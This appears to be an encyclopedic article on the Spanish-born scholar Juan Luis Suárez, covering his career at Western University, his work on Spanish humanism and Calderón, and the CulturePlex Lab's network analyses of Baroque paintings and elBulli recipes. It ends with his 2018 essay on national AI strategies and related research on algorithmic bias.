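# Juan Luis Suárez: career, CulturePlex Lab and the path to writing on AI and society

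## Education, early scholarship and posts at Western University

Juan Luis Suárez is a Spanish-born philosopher and scholar of Hispanic literature. Since 1999 he has worked at Western University in London, Ontario, which older documents call the University of Western Ontario. He is Professor of Hispanic Studies there and directs the CulturePlex Lab, a research group on digital culture that he founded in 2010. His early books dealt with Spanish thought and theatre of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and in recent years he has also written about artificial intelligence and society. Library catalogues list some of his work under his full surname, Suárez Sánchez de León.

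Suárez trained in Hispanism, the academic study of the languages, literatures and cultures of the Spanish-speaking world. Within that field he has mostly studied humanism and the Hispanic Baroque. Humanism began as the Renaissance tradition of education through language and classical texts. In *The Eloquence of Mercury and the Enchantments of Venus*, de Armas (2020) notes that an *umanista* in fifteenth-century Italy was a teacher or student of classical literature. The word later came to cover ideas of human worth that draw on that tradition, and de Armas thinks it has lost much of its precision as a result. The Hispanic Baroque is the art, theatre and thought of Spain and its American territories, mainly in the seventeenth century.

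Suárez's later work belongs to the digital humanities, which use computing to study culture and also study how computing affects culture. A related term, cultural analytics, means the study of culture through large datasets, statistics and visualisation. Suárez told López (2023), in *Humanidades digitales*, that the digital humanities should help people learn again how to live well, which he called the aim of every humanism.

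### Training and first posts

Suárez was born in Badajoz, in south-western Spain, in 1969, according to López. The best source for his degrees is a CV from about 2005 on the Western University website. He earned a first degree in philosophy from the Universidad de Salamanca in 1992, a doctorate in philosophy there in 1995 and a diploma in law in 1996. He completed a second doctorate, in Hispanic Studies, at McGill University in Montreal in 2000. In 2004, by then an associate professor, he earned a master's in management of information systems from the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, a distance-learning university. Western News (2017), Western University's news service, reports that he also holds an executive MBA, but doesn't give the school or date.

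Suárez's 2004 degree, on how organisations run their computer systems, looks out of place on the list because he took it while writing about seventeenth-century drama. In the same years, he used "knowledge management", a phrase from business, in the titles of his research projects. It is unclear from the dates whether the degree led to the research or the other way round.

Suárez first worked at Western as a limited-term assistant professor in the Department of Modern Languages and Literatures in 1999–2000, starting before he had received his doctorate from McGill. He became a regular assistant professor in 2000, an associate professor in 2003 and, according to Western News, a full professor in 2007. By 2017 he was a professor in computer science as well as modern languages.

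He chaired the Spanish graduate programme from the start of his regular appointment in 2000 until 2005. He helped develop a renewed master's degree and a new doctorate in Hispanic Studies, both built around relations between Spain and the Americas, team research and heavy use of information technology. His graduate courses included "Transatlantic Baroque and Complexity". He sat on the university's Senate from 2002 to 2006, joining its planning committee in 2003 and that committee's information technology subcommittee in 2004. He also represented the arts faculty on the council of the science faculty. These minor roles gave him, a specialist in old plays, regular contact with computing and the sciences several years before he had a lab.

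### Pedro de Valencia and the uses of scepticism

Suárez published his book *El pensamiento de Pedro de Valencia* in Badajoz in 1997. Pedro de Valencia, who was born in 1555 in Zafra, in the same province, was a classical and biblical scholar who became royal chronicler in 1607. His *Academica* (1596) is a history of the ancient sceptics, who doubted that anyone could know things for certain. In an 1891 lecture, the scholar Marcelino Menéndez y Pelayo said that Valencia leaned towards the sceptics he described, and many historians repeated the claim. In his book, two articles and an introduction to a 2006 edition of the *Academica*, Suárez argued that Valencia was not a sceptic.

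Suárez gave several reasons for not counting Valencia as a sceptic. He argued that sceptics are conservative because they live by existing custom, whereas Valencia pressed officials for reform on taxes, bread prices and land. He also argued that sceptics contradict themselves, since some criterion of truth must have persuaded them to become sceptics. Montaigne, whom Suárez took as the model sceptic of the age, withdrew into himself and left the social order alone, and Valencia did neither. Finally, Valencia's own opinions are clear only in the dedication, prologue and conclusion of the *Academica*, and he declares no loyalty to the sceptics there.

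In *Los Academica de Pedro de Valencia y el escepticismo en el tardo-renacimiento*, Laursen (2009) credits Suárez with doing more than any other recent scholar to dispel the old view, but rejects most of his reasons. Laursen argues that customs change, so a person can live by custom and still favour reform. He also argues that the ancient sceptics described a way of living and needed no criterion of truth for it. Suárez himself had set out the sceptics' reply in 1997, that they attacked other people's notions of truth and did not mind if their own argument fell too. Most of the recent interpreters Laursen cites find Montaigne sociable and even subversive.

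The constructive half of the thesis has held up better. Suárez argued that Valencia used scepticism as an intellectual tool, taking the arguments that ancient sceptics had made against the Stoics and applying them to witch-hunters, promoters of forged Christian relics in Granada and defenders of a corrupt economy. Laursen accepts a weaker version, in which Valencia reasoned critically about supernatural claims and received wisdom but not about religion or morality. Only one of the texts, on witches, mentions the ancient sceptics by name, so his debt to them is hard to prove. Suárez later returned, on a much larger scale, to the idea that a thinker can adopt a school's methods without its doctrine.

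### Humanism as a set of technologies

Suárez's project "Technologies of Humanism" ran from 2004 to 2006. On his research page at Western University, he separates the historical project of Spanish humanism from the technologies of its intellectual method. He argues that these technologies allowed humanism to survive and are the evidence that it still matters. They include chronography (the ordering and recording of time), knowledge management (roughly, collecting and arranging what people know) and what he calls the "pragmatics of imaginative writing" (what people can do with fiction). He says they all developed when the classical rule of imitating ancient models met America, for which the ancients had left no model.

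Suárez expected the Universidad de Huelva to publish *Tecnologías del humanismo* in 2006, but the catalogue date is 2011 (Suárez Sánchez de León, *Tecnologías del humanismo*). The lab's page for the book is dated July 2016, presumably when somebody posted the entry (CulturePlex Lab, *Tecnologías del Humanismo*, 2016). The abstract on that page sets the argument in what Suárez calls the first globalisation, when exploration and a trade network joining Asia, America and Europe released a flood of information and moved people, goods and money. According to the abstract, humanist tools helped individuals cope with the complicated societies that resulted.

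Meanwhile the Huelva press had issued a broader study, Suárez's *Herederos de Proteo* (2008), or "Heirs of Proteus", which Durán Guerra (2012), in *Paradigmas del humanismo español*, reviewed chapter by chapter. Here Suárez defines humanism as a set of technologies of information, knowledge and action for adapting human life to the complexity of the modern world. He finds three overlapping methods, or paradigms, in its Spanish version:

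- The historiographical paradigm dates from the fifteenth century, when educated servants of the crown wrote histories that gave the emerging state an origin and gave nobles and scholars a place in it.
- The philological paradigm is the work of the grammarian Antonio de Nebrija and his generation, who renewed grammar, stressed rhetoric in public life and purged ancient texts of errors.
- The theological paradigm takes in biblical scholarship, the followers of Erasmus and the theologian-jurists of Salamanca, and its concern is the inner life of the individual.

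Suárez dates Spanish humanism from the early fifteenth century to the early seventeenth, with its peak between 1480 and 1530. He argues that it declined because the monarchy could not combine its Castilian, European and American inheritances into one political project. He sees its limits in the failure of Charles V's idea of empire and in the debate over whether the Indigenous peoples of America were fully human. After that, humanism was finished as a project but continued as a practice, above all in literature.

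The title refers to the Greek sea god who could take any shape. In the *Fabula de homine* (1518) by the humanist Juan Luis Vives, man performs on a stage before the gods as a plant, then various beasts, then a good citizen and finally a god, so convincingly that they invite him to sit with them. Suárez reads the fable as the humanists' theory that people have no fixed nature and become what they imitate. Durán Guerra, an admiring reviewer, considers this the book's central thesis but wanted more on how far humanism depended on metaphysics, since imitation presupposes a model and a copy.

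Suárez sees the humanist as the forerunner of the modern intellectual, with the same trust in words, the same wish to influence those in power and, most important, the same refusal to specialise. In the seventeenth century, philosophers and scientists pushed humanists back into philology and history, and later generations dated modernity from Descartes. Like the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, Suárez thinks this dating is a basic error because it hides the cultural revolution of the sixteenth century.

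"Technology" in these books covers everything from the mechanical clock and paper to grammar and fiction, so readers learn little about any one of them from the word. The broad term is useful in practice because it let Suárez ask of a sixteenth-century text, as one would of a tool, what people could do with it that they could not do before.

### Calderón's theatre as virtual reality

Suárez's writing on literature in these years was mostly about Pedro Calderón de la Barca (1600–1681), the leading dramatist of the Spanish court. His book *El escenario de la imaginación* (2002) is about the role of imagination in Calderón's drama. In the project "Calderón: The Invention of Modern Time" (2004–2007), he studied how time was treated in dramatic theory around 1600, in playhouse technology and in the plays themselves. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council funded it with a $51,962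 grant. In another project, he worked on *La vida es sueño* (*Life Is a Dream*), in which a prince can no longer tell waking from dreaming. Suárez interpreted it as a play about reading, which he saw as a way of adapting to an unstable world.

He also did more conventional scholarship at the same time. Western and the Universidad de Navarra undertook a critical edition of Calderón's more than one hundred comedias, the full-length plays of the Spanish stage. Western's researchers were to edit 15 of the 60 planned for the first phase and manage the project's electronic resources. Suárez, Ignacio Arellano and Jesús Pérez Magallón also wrote the introduction to a journal issue on Golden Age drama, *Ángulos y perspectivas* (2004).

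*Para una teoría de la realidad virtual en Calderón* (2012) proposes treating Calderón's plays as virtual reality. Suárez answers the charge of anachronism with Rob Shields's argument in *The Virtual* that the modern dispute about the virtual began with the Reformation, when Catholics held that Christ's body was actually present in the Eucharist and Protestant theologians held that it was virtually present. Shields also maintains that the virtual is real and that its opposite is the concrete. A memory or a dream, for instance, is real but cannot be touched.

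Suárez applies this to the stage, treating a play as a virtual reality that each printing or performance makes concrete in a different way. Calderón's *La fiera, el rayo y la piedra* was performed for a courtly audience at the Buen Retiro palace in 1652 and also appeared in a printed volume. On this view, neither version is a copy of the other, so the old dispute over whether the text or the performance is the true play no longer arises.

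In either case, the audience receives a simulation. Suárez draws on evolutionary accounts of fiction, such as Brian Boyd's, in which stories let people rehearse social situations at little risk and practise working out what others intend. Calderón's audiences have plenty to work out, since his characters often speak under a false identity to someone who is also pretending. As seventeenth-century Madrid grew, theatre had to do this for larger and more mixed crowds. Suárez argues that Calderón's court spectacles used machinery and borrowed from other arts to hold so many people's attention at once.

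Suárez ends by arguing that the seventeenth and twenty-first centuries share a life made more complex by globalisation, a culture that people experience virtually, and the use of art to keep that complexity under control. He therefore proposes that schools build courses around Calderón to prepare young people for a world of many media in which they may lose track of who they are. The article describes no such course and no trial with students, and the parallel is loose enough that it might also fit the nineteenth century. But by this point Suárez, a historian of theatre, is using his historical work to give advice on how to live with digital technology.

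### Prizes, administration and the Royal Society

The government of Ontario recognized this research by awarding Suárez the $15,000 Polanyi Prize for Literature in 2002 and then a $150,000 Premier's Research Excellence Award for 2005–2010. The second award funded "Knowledge Management in the Hispanic Baroque", his part of a large international project on Baroque culture. Western named him a Faculty Scholar for 2005–2007, and its student council put him on its teaching honour roll two years in a row.

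In 2017 Suárez moved into senior administration, starting a five-year term as Associate Vice-President (Research) on 1 July. John Capone, then vice-president for research, told Western News there was concern that some areas of the university were not as strongly represented as others. Suárez's post was new and was meant to support the social sciences, arts and humanities, while the computer scientist Mark Daley did the same job for science and engineering. In a second Western News article (2017), Suárez said more bluntly that the "time of retreat" was over for the humanities and that their scholars had to join in work on problems that no single discipline could solve. He named artificial intelligence as one of several examples, along with robotics, genetic conditions, climate change and migration.

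Suárez had probably left the post by the summer of 2021, though Western seems never to have announced when he left. Kueneman (2021), in *Appointments of Western's Associate Vice-Presidents (Research)*, reports three new holders of the title from 1 July 2021, a year before his term was due to end. One of them was Jacquelyn Burkell, whose responsibilities include funding for the social sciences, arts and humanities (Western University, *Jacquelyn Burkell*). Valerie Oosterveld, a law professor, took over the job in July 2026 (Education News Canada, 2026).

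The Royal Society of Canada, the country's national academy, elected Suárez a Fellow in 2025, one of 102 that year. Its citation in *Class of 2025* (2025) calls him a "philosopher, creator, and public intellectual" and credits him with helping to redefine humanistic methods for the digital age. Western News, his employer's news outlet, went further, citing "multiple field-defining achievements" in digital humanities and calling him a world-renowned pioneer of cultural analytics. The current biography on Western University's *Juan-Luis Suarez* page repeats both texts almost word for word. It also lists him as a member of the university's Centre for Transitional Justice and Post-conflict Reconstruction.

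## The CulturePlex Lab and its research on cultural networks

Suárez founded the CulturePlex Lab while leading a large project on the Hispanic Baroque, for which he could not find suitable research tools. The project began in 2007 and produced the lab's first large database. The lab's researchers started with Baroque paintings and have since studied restaurant recipes, a peace agreement and art exhibitions. In much of this work they represent culture as a network, in which people, works or ideas are points and the relations between them are lines.

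### The Hispanic Baroque project

Suárez had outlined the project before he had the money for it. On his research page at Western University, he described the transatlantic Baroque as a cultural system with three "attractors": information, representation and domination. In the mathematics of changing systems, an attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into, as a pendulum comes to rest at the bottom of its swing. Suárez proposed to map the complexity of Baroque culture through the interactions of the three. For instance, a hypothetical painting of a saint in a Peruvian church could convey doctrine, give worshippers an image of who they were and support Spanish rule at the same time. He attached no measurements to the attractors in this outline, so the term is mainly a metaphor there.

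Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council funded the project with a Major Collaborative Research Initiatives grant of $2.5 million, about 48 times what it had given Suárez for his work on time in Calderón. Contributions from partners brought the budget close to $4 million, according to Western University's *The Hispanic Baroque* (2007). The money was to support 35 researchers in seven countries for seven years, in fields from musicology and anthropology to architecture and mathematics. They wanted to find the most common and durable Baroque patterns of behaviour and representation, relate them to how societies organised themselves, and explain why such patterns have returned in modern "Neo-Baroque" culture. They also committed to creating new research tools for the humanities.

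Much of the project was ordinary scholarship. José Jouve-Martín, a specialist in colonial Latin America, belonged to its group on conflicting identities and organised a symposium in Montreal in 2008 with Jesús Pérez Magallón. At a project meeting in Liverpool two years later, he spoke about race and medicine in colonial Lima (McGill University's *José R. Jouve-Martín* page lists both events). Computing was initially one of the project's several aims, and that work continued after the grant ended.

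### Founding, staff and teaching

When the lab opened, Western News reported that Suárez and his team had soon decided the available tools were too crude to track where Baroque culture began and how it spread. A critic can identify the symbols and influences in a single poem, but Suárez wanted to compare many paintings, texts and people at once and follow the changes across an ocean. The Canada Foundation for Innovation gave $500,000 to set up the CulturePlex Lab in Western's University College. On an earlier version of the lab's *Our Team* page, Suárez dates the founding to 2010 and says he wanted a creative place to help define the digital transformation.

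One of the lab's first recruits was Javier de la Rosa, a software developer from Spain, who told Western News that humanities scholars were using methods that had not evolved for a long time. He worked on Transfer Cloud, a program for turning scans of old handwriting and print into digital text. He also built SylvaDB with Suárez and Fernando Sancho-Caparrini, a computer scientist at the University of Seville. It manages graph databases, which store information as points and links instead of rows in a table. De la Rosa and Suárez also wrote a paper applying machine learning to the disputed authorship of *Lazarillo de Tormes*, an anonymous sixteenth-century Spanish novel.

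De la Rosa wrote his 2016 doctoral thesis at the lab, on machine learning in the humanities, and several other collaborators were also students there. Élika Ortega's 2013 thesis was about reader participation in stories told across several media, and Antonio Jiménez-Mavillard's 2016 thesis was about Bullipedia, an online encyclopedia of cooking. The CulturePlex Lab thesis list also includes Daniel Varona's work on bias in AI and studies of YouTube gaming communities and colonial paintings of racial categories. Some of these theses were for degrees in Hispanic Studies. Western University's *Hispanic Studies Thesis List* includes a master's thesis, supervised by Suárez, on polarisation during the 2017 Catalan elections, alongside studies of bilingual grammar and the perception of Spanish stress.

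The CulturePlex Lab is small and still depends on students. Its current *Our Team* page lists ten people, seven of them working towards a doctorate or master's degree. Yadira Lizama-Mué, a software engineer who completed her doctorate in 2023, manages projects as a postdoctoral fellow.

Undergraduates have also worked with the lab through Western's minor in digital humanities. In one term-long course they produced TheCulturist.ca, an experiment in independent journalism. More recent courses train students to design "immersive experiences", and the doctoral student Ana Ruiz-Segarra develops virtual-reality games for teaching the humanities. This work resembles what Suárez had recommended in his essay on Calderón, although it does not focus on Calderón.

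### Mapping Baroque paintings

The lab's best-documented work on the Baroque is a network of paintings. Suárez, Sancho and de la Rosa (2011) analysed an early version with more than 11,000 artworks in *The Art-Space of a Global Community*. Suárez, Sancho-Caparrini and colleagues (2013), including Ortega, de la Rosa and David Brown, presented a fuller method in *Towards a digital geography of Hispanic Baroque art*. Brown also worked with Suárez on the geography of publishing in the Spanish Golden Age and, with Ortega, on graph databases for literary study.

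The team started from a remark by the art historian Thomas DaCosta Kaufmann that political and artistic geography do not coincide. National histories of art sort paintings by country, such as Spain, Mexico or Peru. The team wanted to see which groups would appear if they sorted the paintings by content instead.

Their database held more than 12,000 paintings and 1,500 creators from the territories of the Spanish monarchy, from the sixteenth century to the early nineteenth. Researchers tagged each painting by hand from a list of over 200 descriptors, such as "religious", "civil" and "portrait". The median number of tags per painting was six. The team kept only paintings with six or more, because including the others produced many more clusters and made the results harder to interpret. Tagging mistakes also matter less when each work has many tags. But this rule could have excluded up to half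 of the paintings, and the final map is neat partly because of it.

Next, the team turned the paintings into a network. Each painting became a point, and the number of descriptors that two paintings shared became the weight of the link between them. If *D*ᵢ is the set of descriptors for painting *i*, the weight is:

*w*ᵢⱼ = |*D*ᵢ ∩ *D*ⱼ|

The four paintings below are an invented illustration, with only four descriptors each to keep it short.

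| Painting | Made in | Descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lima | religious, Virgin Mary, angels, gold |
| B | Seville | religious, Virgin Mary, angels, saint |
| C | Mexico City | religious, portrait, inscription, nun |
| D | Madrid | civil, portrait, inscription, coat of arms |

A and B share three descriptors, so their link has a weight of three. C and D share two. C is also religious, like A and B, so it has a link of weight one to each of them, while D shares no descriptors with either. The weights add up to seven, of which five (71 per cent) lie within the pairs A–B and C–D. If each painting kept its total weight but the links fell at random, about 51 per cent would lie within those pairs. The difference, 0.20, is the grouping's modularity, and no other division of these four paintings has a higher one. Each pair joins a Spanish painting to an American one, although no descriptor names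 a place.

The team did the same with thousands of paintings, in twelve networks each covering 25 years between 1550 and 1850. They placed the resulting clusters on a flat map so that clusters with similar descriptors sat close together. They accepted that some distances would be wrong, since two dimensions cannot represent all the differences among so many descriptors. They compared clusters from one period to the next to infer which had developed from which.

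Religious works dominated for most of the three centuries, but civil subjects grew more common in the eighteenth and were the most common by the start of the nineteenth. Portraits increased throughout. Between 1550 and 1650, paintings from Spain, Mexico and Peru formed fairly distinct clusters. Over the next hundred years the clusters moved closer together, which Suárez and colleagues attribute to an excess of religious content. After 1750 they diverged again in some subjects, which the team connects with Latin American independence.

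The team also looked for the best-connected painters. From 1550 to 1650 these were Vicente Carducho, Peter Paul Rubens and "anonymous", and from 1750 to 1850 the only one was the Mexican painter Miguel Cabrera. "Anonymous" pools the work of many unknown artists and would have many links in almost any network. Cabrera's position is more interesting because it contradicts the view of American art as an offshoot of Europe. Suárez and colleagues call him the most influential painter on both sides of the Atlantic, but the shared descriptors show only that paintings are alike, not who copied whom. By 2013 the lab had taken up that question and was tracing the routes by which Rubens's work inspired Latin American painters, according to Western University's *Landmark study explores Hispanic Baroque while reinventing digital humanities research* (2013).

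The database listed both the original and present locations of some paintings. Most of the recorded movement was from Mexico and Peru to Europe, with less to North America. This is the article's least ambiguous result because it depends on documented places rather than tags.

The team goes too far in its largest claim, that the paintings' shared Catholic content "proves" that a global community, however fragile, formed after the European expansion into the Americas. Similar altarpieces in Lima and Seville show that the Church and its painters used the same subjects in both places, but worshippers in the two cities may have felt little connection to one another. The database also includes only paintings that survived and were catalogued. It is a good way to find patterns that nobody would notice by looking at one painting at a time, but historians still have to explain them.

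### Creativity at elBulli

Suárez and Sancho-Caparrini next applied network analysis to elBulli, a restaurant on the Catalan coast that closed in 2011. Its chef, Ferran Adrià, had become famous for foams, "airs" and other inventions. In 2007 the art exhibition Documenta made the restaurant one of its pavilions, and critics argued over whether cooking belonged there. Adrià's team had catalogued its own work in unusual detail, which made elBulli a convenient place to study how creative people work.

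Suárez and Sancho Caparrini (2013), in *Evolving Creativity*, turned the catalogues for 1987–2005 into a graph database. Its points included recipes, ingredients, techniques, flavours, temperatures, years and 4,636 "preparations" (finished components, such as a foam, that cooks combine into a dish). The researchers queried the database by following paths, for example from "savoury" through every savoury preparation and the recipes that used it to families of recipes. They then added new links between points, weighting each link by the number of paths between its two points.

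They found three phases. Until 1997 the team mastered the techniques of high cuisine, from 1998 to 2001 it looked for a language of its own, and from 2002 it turned creativity into a system. Dishes had fewer than three preparations on average until 2001 and between five and six in the last phase. Output rose from about 25 dishes a year to about 120. Their explanation is that a new recipe gives a cook one dish, whereas a new technique or preparation can give many related ones. A preparation can also become an ingredient in another preparation, which multiplies the possibilities.

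This account of how the kitchen worked is persuasive, but it is close to the kitchen's own. The categories came from elBulli's catalogues, and the authors say their results match what experts had already concluded. Adrià's team also began studying and documenting its work in detail in 2002, so some of the growth after that date may come from better record-keeping.

Eight years later, Jimenez-Mavillard and Suarez (2021), in *A computational approach for creativity assessment of culinary products*, tried to measure the creativity of individual dishes. They described each of 1,214 recipes by the presence or absence of 2,130 ingredients and 235 techniques, giving a row of 2,365 ones and zeros. They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to guess the year of each recipe. The score for a guess was:

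1 − |true year − predicted year| / 18

The divisor is the largest possible error between 1987 and 2005. The program averaged 0.91, which means that it missed by about 1.6 years.

The most informative ingredients were agar, water, sugar and salt, and the most informative techniques were crushing and boiling. Most recipes in 1987 involved boiling, but only about 30 per cent did in 2005. Spherification (making liquid-filled spheres) and liquid nitrogen, which many people associate with this kind of cooking, were not among the twenty most informative techniques.

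In a second test, the researchers trained the program only on recipes from before a given year and had it date that year's dishes. It usually assigned them to the years just before, and for 1989, 1992, 1995, 1999 and 2004 it put more than 90 per cent in the previous year. Jimenez-Mavillard and Suarez conclude that creativity at elBulli was gradual, and that the cooks mostly made new dishes by recombining ingredients and techniques they already knew.

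The conclusion is plausible and agrees with earlier research on the restaurant, but the measure is weaker than the score of 0.91 suggests. The authors assume that all elBulli recipes are creative, that novelty is a fair estimate of creativity and that a recipe's year is a fair estimate of its novelty. A dull dish from 2005 therefore counts as more creative than a brilliant one from 1990. The program is good at dating recipes, but the dates measure creativity only if these assumptions hold.

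Another problem with the second test is that it can hardly detect a radical invention. If a technique first appeared in 2003, no recipe in the training data used it, so the program could not learn anything about it. The program had to date the dish by its familiar parts and could only choose an earlier year. The test can still show that much of elBulli's cooking carried over from season to season.

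Measures like these can show when a kitchen's ingredients and techniques changed, how quickly they changed and which ones lasted. They can also correct the legend of a break in 2002. The second test groups 2003 with 1999–2001, so the break is much clearer in the number of preparations than in the mix of ingredients and techniques. But a list of ingredients leaves out proportions, order and presentation, and neither study includes diners' views on whether a dish surprised them or tasted good.

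### Colombia and the language of peace

Lizama-Mué's main subject has been peacebuilding. In 2020 she and Suárez published two papers about the language of Colombia's peace agreement, which the government and the FARC guerrillas signed in 2016 after half a century of war. *Victims of Language* presents language as a precondition of transitional justice, meaning the courts, truth commissions and reparations a society uses to deal with past violence. The subtitle of *Why language matters?* includes the phrase "passing theory", probably a reference to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who used it for the understanding that a speaker and a listener work out as they talk.

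Colombia has become one of the lab's regular subjects. The lab lists a chapter by Suárez and Erin Huner on Twitter and Colombia's 2018 presidential election, and Suárez's book on the cultural network of the country's central bank, which runs museums and libraries. Two members of the lab have studied reconciliation through murals and food. This interest in Colombia helps explain why Suárez, a scholar of the Baroque, belongs to a centre for transitional justice.

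### Reassembling and generating networks

After more than a decade of such projects, Suárez (2024) set out a general theory in *Reassembling and Generating Cultural Networks*. He starts from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's view that reality consists more of processes and relations than of fixed things. People divide the world into separate objects through the relations they form with it, which Suárez calls "discretizing" the world. A cultural network arises when an object that completes one person's relation to the world also becomes part of another person's. For example, two people who have read the same book are connected through it even if they never meet. Suárez thinks these networks help people understand and adapt to their surroundings.

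On this definition, a cultural network needs at least two kinds of points, one for people and one for objects or symbols. The main network in the lab's best-known study did not meet the definition, because it linked Baroque paintings only to other paintings and mostly left out the people who made, bought or prayed to them.

Suárez distinguishes two ways of working with cultural networks. One is to reconstruct a network that existed in the past, which he calls "reassembling", a term he takes from the sociologist Bruno Latour. Because only evidence of the network survives, researchers must say where they have drawn its boundaries and what their data leave out. For example, the art historian Nuria Rodríguez-Ortega worked with Bárbara Romero Ferrón and Suárez to study the social network behind the first volumes of Spain's national catalogue of monuments, using the correspondence of its compiler,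 Manuel Gómez-Moreno, from 1894 to 1902. Rodríguez-Ortega has also worked with Suárez and Varona on *Counting is not Enough*, a paper about how to model the relevance of art exhibitions.

Generating a cultural network means proposing one that has never existed but could exist in the future or could have existed in the past. Artists and novelists already do this, and Suárez adds generative AI based on large language models as another method. He expects such systems to work through inertia and path dependence, meaning that what has already happened limits what is likely to come next. A model trained on a culture's records could extend that culture's patterns into new networks.

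A generated network is much harder to check than a reassembled one. A newly discovered bundle of letters could show that a reconstruction of Gómez-Moreno's circle was wrong, and a prediction about the future can turn out to be false, but no archival evidence can disprove a generated past that never happened. Suárez leaves it to later research to find out how reliable the generated networks are and how far ahead they can reach.

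## First work on artificial intelligence, 2018 to 2022

The CulturePlex Lab used machine learning for several years before Suárez wrote about artificial intelligence. Its researchers had applied it to literature and art, in studies of the authorship of *Lazarillo de Tormes* and the attractiveness of painted faces. The earliest titles about AI on the lab's publication list date from 2018.

Two of them appeared that summer in the July–August issue of *Revista de Occidente*, a Madrid review founded by the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. One was Suárez's essay on national AI strategies, and the other, by his doctoral student Daniel Varona, was about the ethical responsibility of people who design AI systems. Suárez's essay opens with a speech from the end of March "this year", so he must have finished it between April and the summer.

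He then co-wrote two works on AI. A 2019 article with Dago Cáceres Aguilar deals with literature and artificial creativity in the age of the "singularity", the hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence. A 2021 chapter with Fernando Sancho-Caparrini is about simulating cultural networks with artificial agents that tag things, so the lab was still using AI as a tool as well as writing about it. All this work predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Most of the lab's writing on AI in these years was about software that sorts or scores people.

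### The essay on national strategies

In *La nacionalización de la estrategia en torno a la inteligencia artificial*, Suárez (2018) uses "nationalisation" to mean that national governments take charge of AI strategy, not that they take over companies. He begins with President Emmanuel Macron's announcement at the Collège de France in Paris that he wanted France to become a world power in AI. Suárez interprets the speech as a claim on the future, with a president turning a subject that people had discussed in magical or apocalyptic terms into a matter of budgets and education.

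Suárez thought Macron was reclaiming ethics and job creation, two areas where politicians had lost influence since the late 1990s. On ethics, he argued that with globalisation, economic power moved to a network of global cities, nation states lost much of their control over it, and public debate about values declined. He blamed popular discontent on the decline of that debate at least as much as on economic liberalisation.

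Suárez called AI the most dystopian of the digital technologies, but also saw an opportunity in it. When machines learn faster than people and take over systems people used to run, a nation has to discuss who has rights, how its children should live and what it wants to become. He hoped countries would design these mixed systems of humans and machines around values they had openly debated.

Suárez accepts that AI may eliminate whole kinds of work. As he describes it, Macron was betting that enough of the new jobs would be in France to leave its workers better off. That would also help him against populists, who drew support from people who had lost work first to outsourcing and then to robots. Macron also wanted to make Europe a third power beside China and the United States, although its fragmented market had produced few large technology companies. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had said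 he was unsure what values lay behind Macron's rhetoric, and Suárez answers that they emerge clearly in events like this one. That is generous, since a speech shows which values a president wants to be associated with, and there were no results yet to judge.

In 2017 Canada's federal government committed $125 million to research institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. Suárez, who works in Canada, contrasts its policymaking with that of France, where the president sets the priorities. Canadian strategy emerges from dealings among the federal government, provinces, cities and universities. He defends the resulting "alphabet soup" of agencies, arguing that it reduces friction and gives people practice in collaborating within complex systems, which he considers the most important ability in a globalised age.

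Suárez also argues that Canada would have had no AI strategy to announce if public bodies had paid only for applied research. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton had worked there for years on kinds of machine learning that were neither a scientific nor a commercial priority. He extends the point to the humanities and social sciences. This argument benefits his own field, but the history of AI research in Canada does support the case for funding basic research.

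Toronto was the only city outside the United States on Amazon's shortlist for a second headquarters, which was expected to bring 50,000 jobs. Suárez hoped it would win and compared winning to hosting the Olympics every year for twenty years, but he also warned about house prices and pressure on public services. Amazon chose American sites that November.

South Korea planned to spend two billion US dollars on AI by 2022 and to train 1,370 leading AI specialists. Suárez noticed that its public announcements seemed to leave out ethics, and suggested that "Eastern spirituality" might distinguish less sharply between humans and machines. He qualifies this with "perhaps" but offers no evidence, and government announcements are a poor guide to what a population believes. He is more convincing when he links the plan to wounded pride after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a Korean champion at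 the game of Go.

For the United States, he relies on two reports that the Obama administration published in October 2016. In them, the administration proposed that government do the work that companies were likely to neglect, such as long-term research and shared public datasets. His account of American policy ends with those reports, although Donald Trump had been president for about eighteen months when the essay came out.

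Suárez concludes that three political convictions seem to lie behind the strategies: that governments play a fundamental part in their countries' futures, that the state must regulate and direct those futures, and that AI will change absolutely everything. He attributes these convictions to governments and doesn't say outright that he shares them, though he writes approvingly of France and Canada. He says much less about how a state could control the companies that owned most of the technology, a problem he took up later in writing about digital platforms.

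Suárez does not discuss Spanish AI policy, and he mentions Spain's autonomous communities only to explain what a Canadian province is. Spain presented an AI strategy in December 2020. Its seven goals included world leadership in Spanish-language AI and a global debate on humanist values (Spanish Government, 2020). The European Union went further in 2024 with its AI Act, which imposes binding rules.

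### Varona and the automation of bias

Varona came to the lab from software engineering and took his doctorate in Hispanic Studies. He and Suárez studied algorithmic decision-making (ADM) systems, software that makes or supports decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. According to his thesis, *Design of a Capability and Maturity Model for the Development of Trustworthy ADM Systems* (Varona Cordero, 2022), Varona carried out the analysis and wrote the text of their 2020 and 2021 papers, while Suárez supplied background and advised on the results. The papers are therefore better evidence of the lab's interests than of Suárez's own opinions.

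In the first, *Machine learning's limitations in avoiding automation of bias*, Varona, Lizama-Mué and Suárez (2020) asked why machine learning so often automates prejudice. They searched two academic databases for recent research and compared the methods it proposed for making predictions fair. According to an abstract on the lab's website, the survey covered literature up to 2018, but the published version changes this to 2020. The project therefore probably started around the time of the two essays.

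The main distinction is between evaluating fairness, which means testing a finished program for unequal results, and assuring it, which means planning for fairness from the first stage of a project. Varona and his co-authors found that researchers who wrote of "assurance" were usually only evaluating fairness.

Varona gives the details in an extended version of the paper that opens his thesis. One common method is to hide protected attributes such as race from the program. He calls this "demographic parity", though computer scientists normally use that name for a rule that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. Hiding race often fails because other information, such as a postal code, can stand in for it. People also guess at hidden information. When some American employers could no longer ask about criminal records on application forms, they assumed white applicants were less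 likely than Black applicants to have one, which gave white applicants an advantage.

Another method is to balance a program's errors across groups. Suppose a program predicts who will commit another crime, and in each of two groups it wrongly flags 10 of every 100 people who would not. It treats the groups alike by this measure, but the people it wrongly flags may still go to prison for longer. Varona argues that being equally wrong about both groups does not make the program fair.

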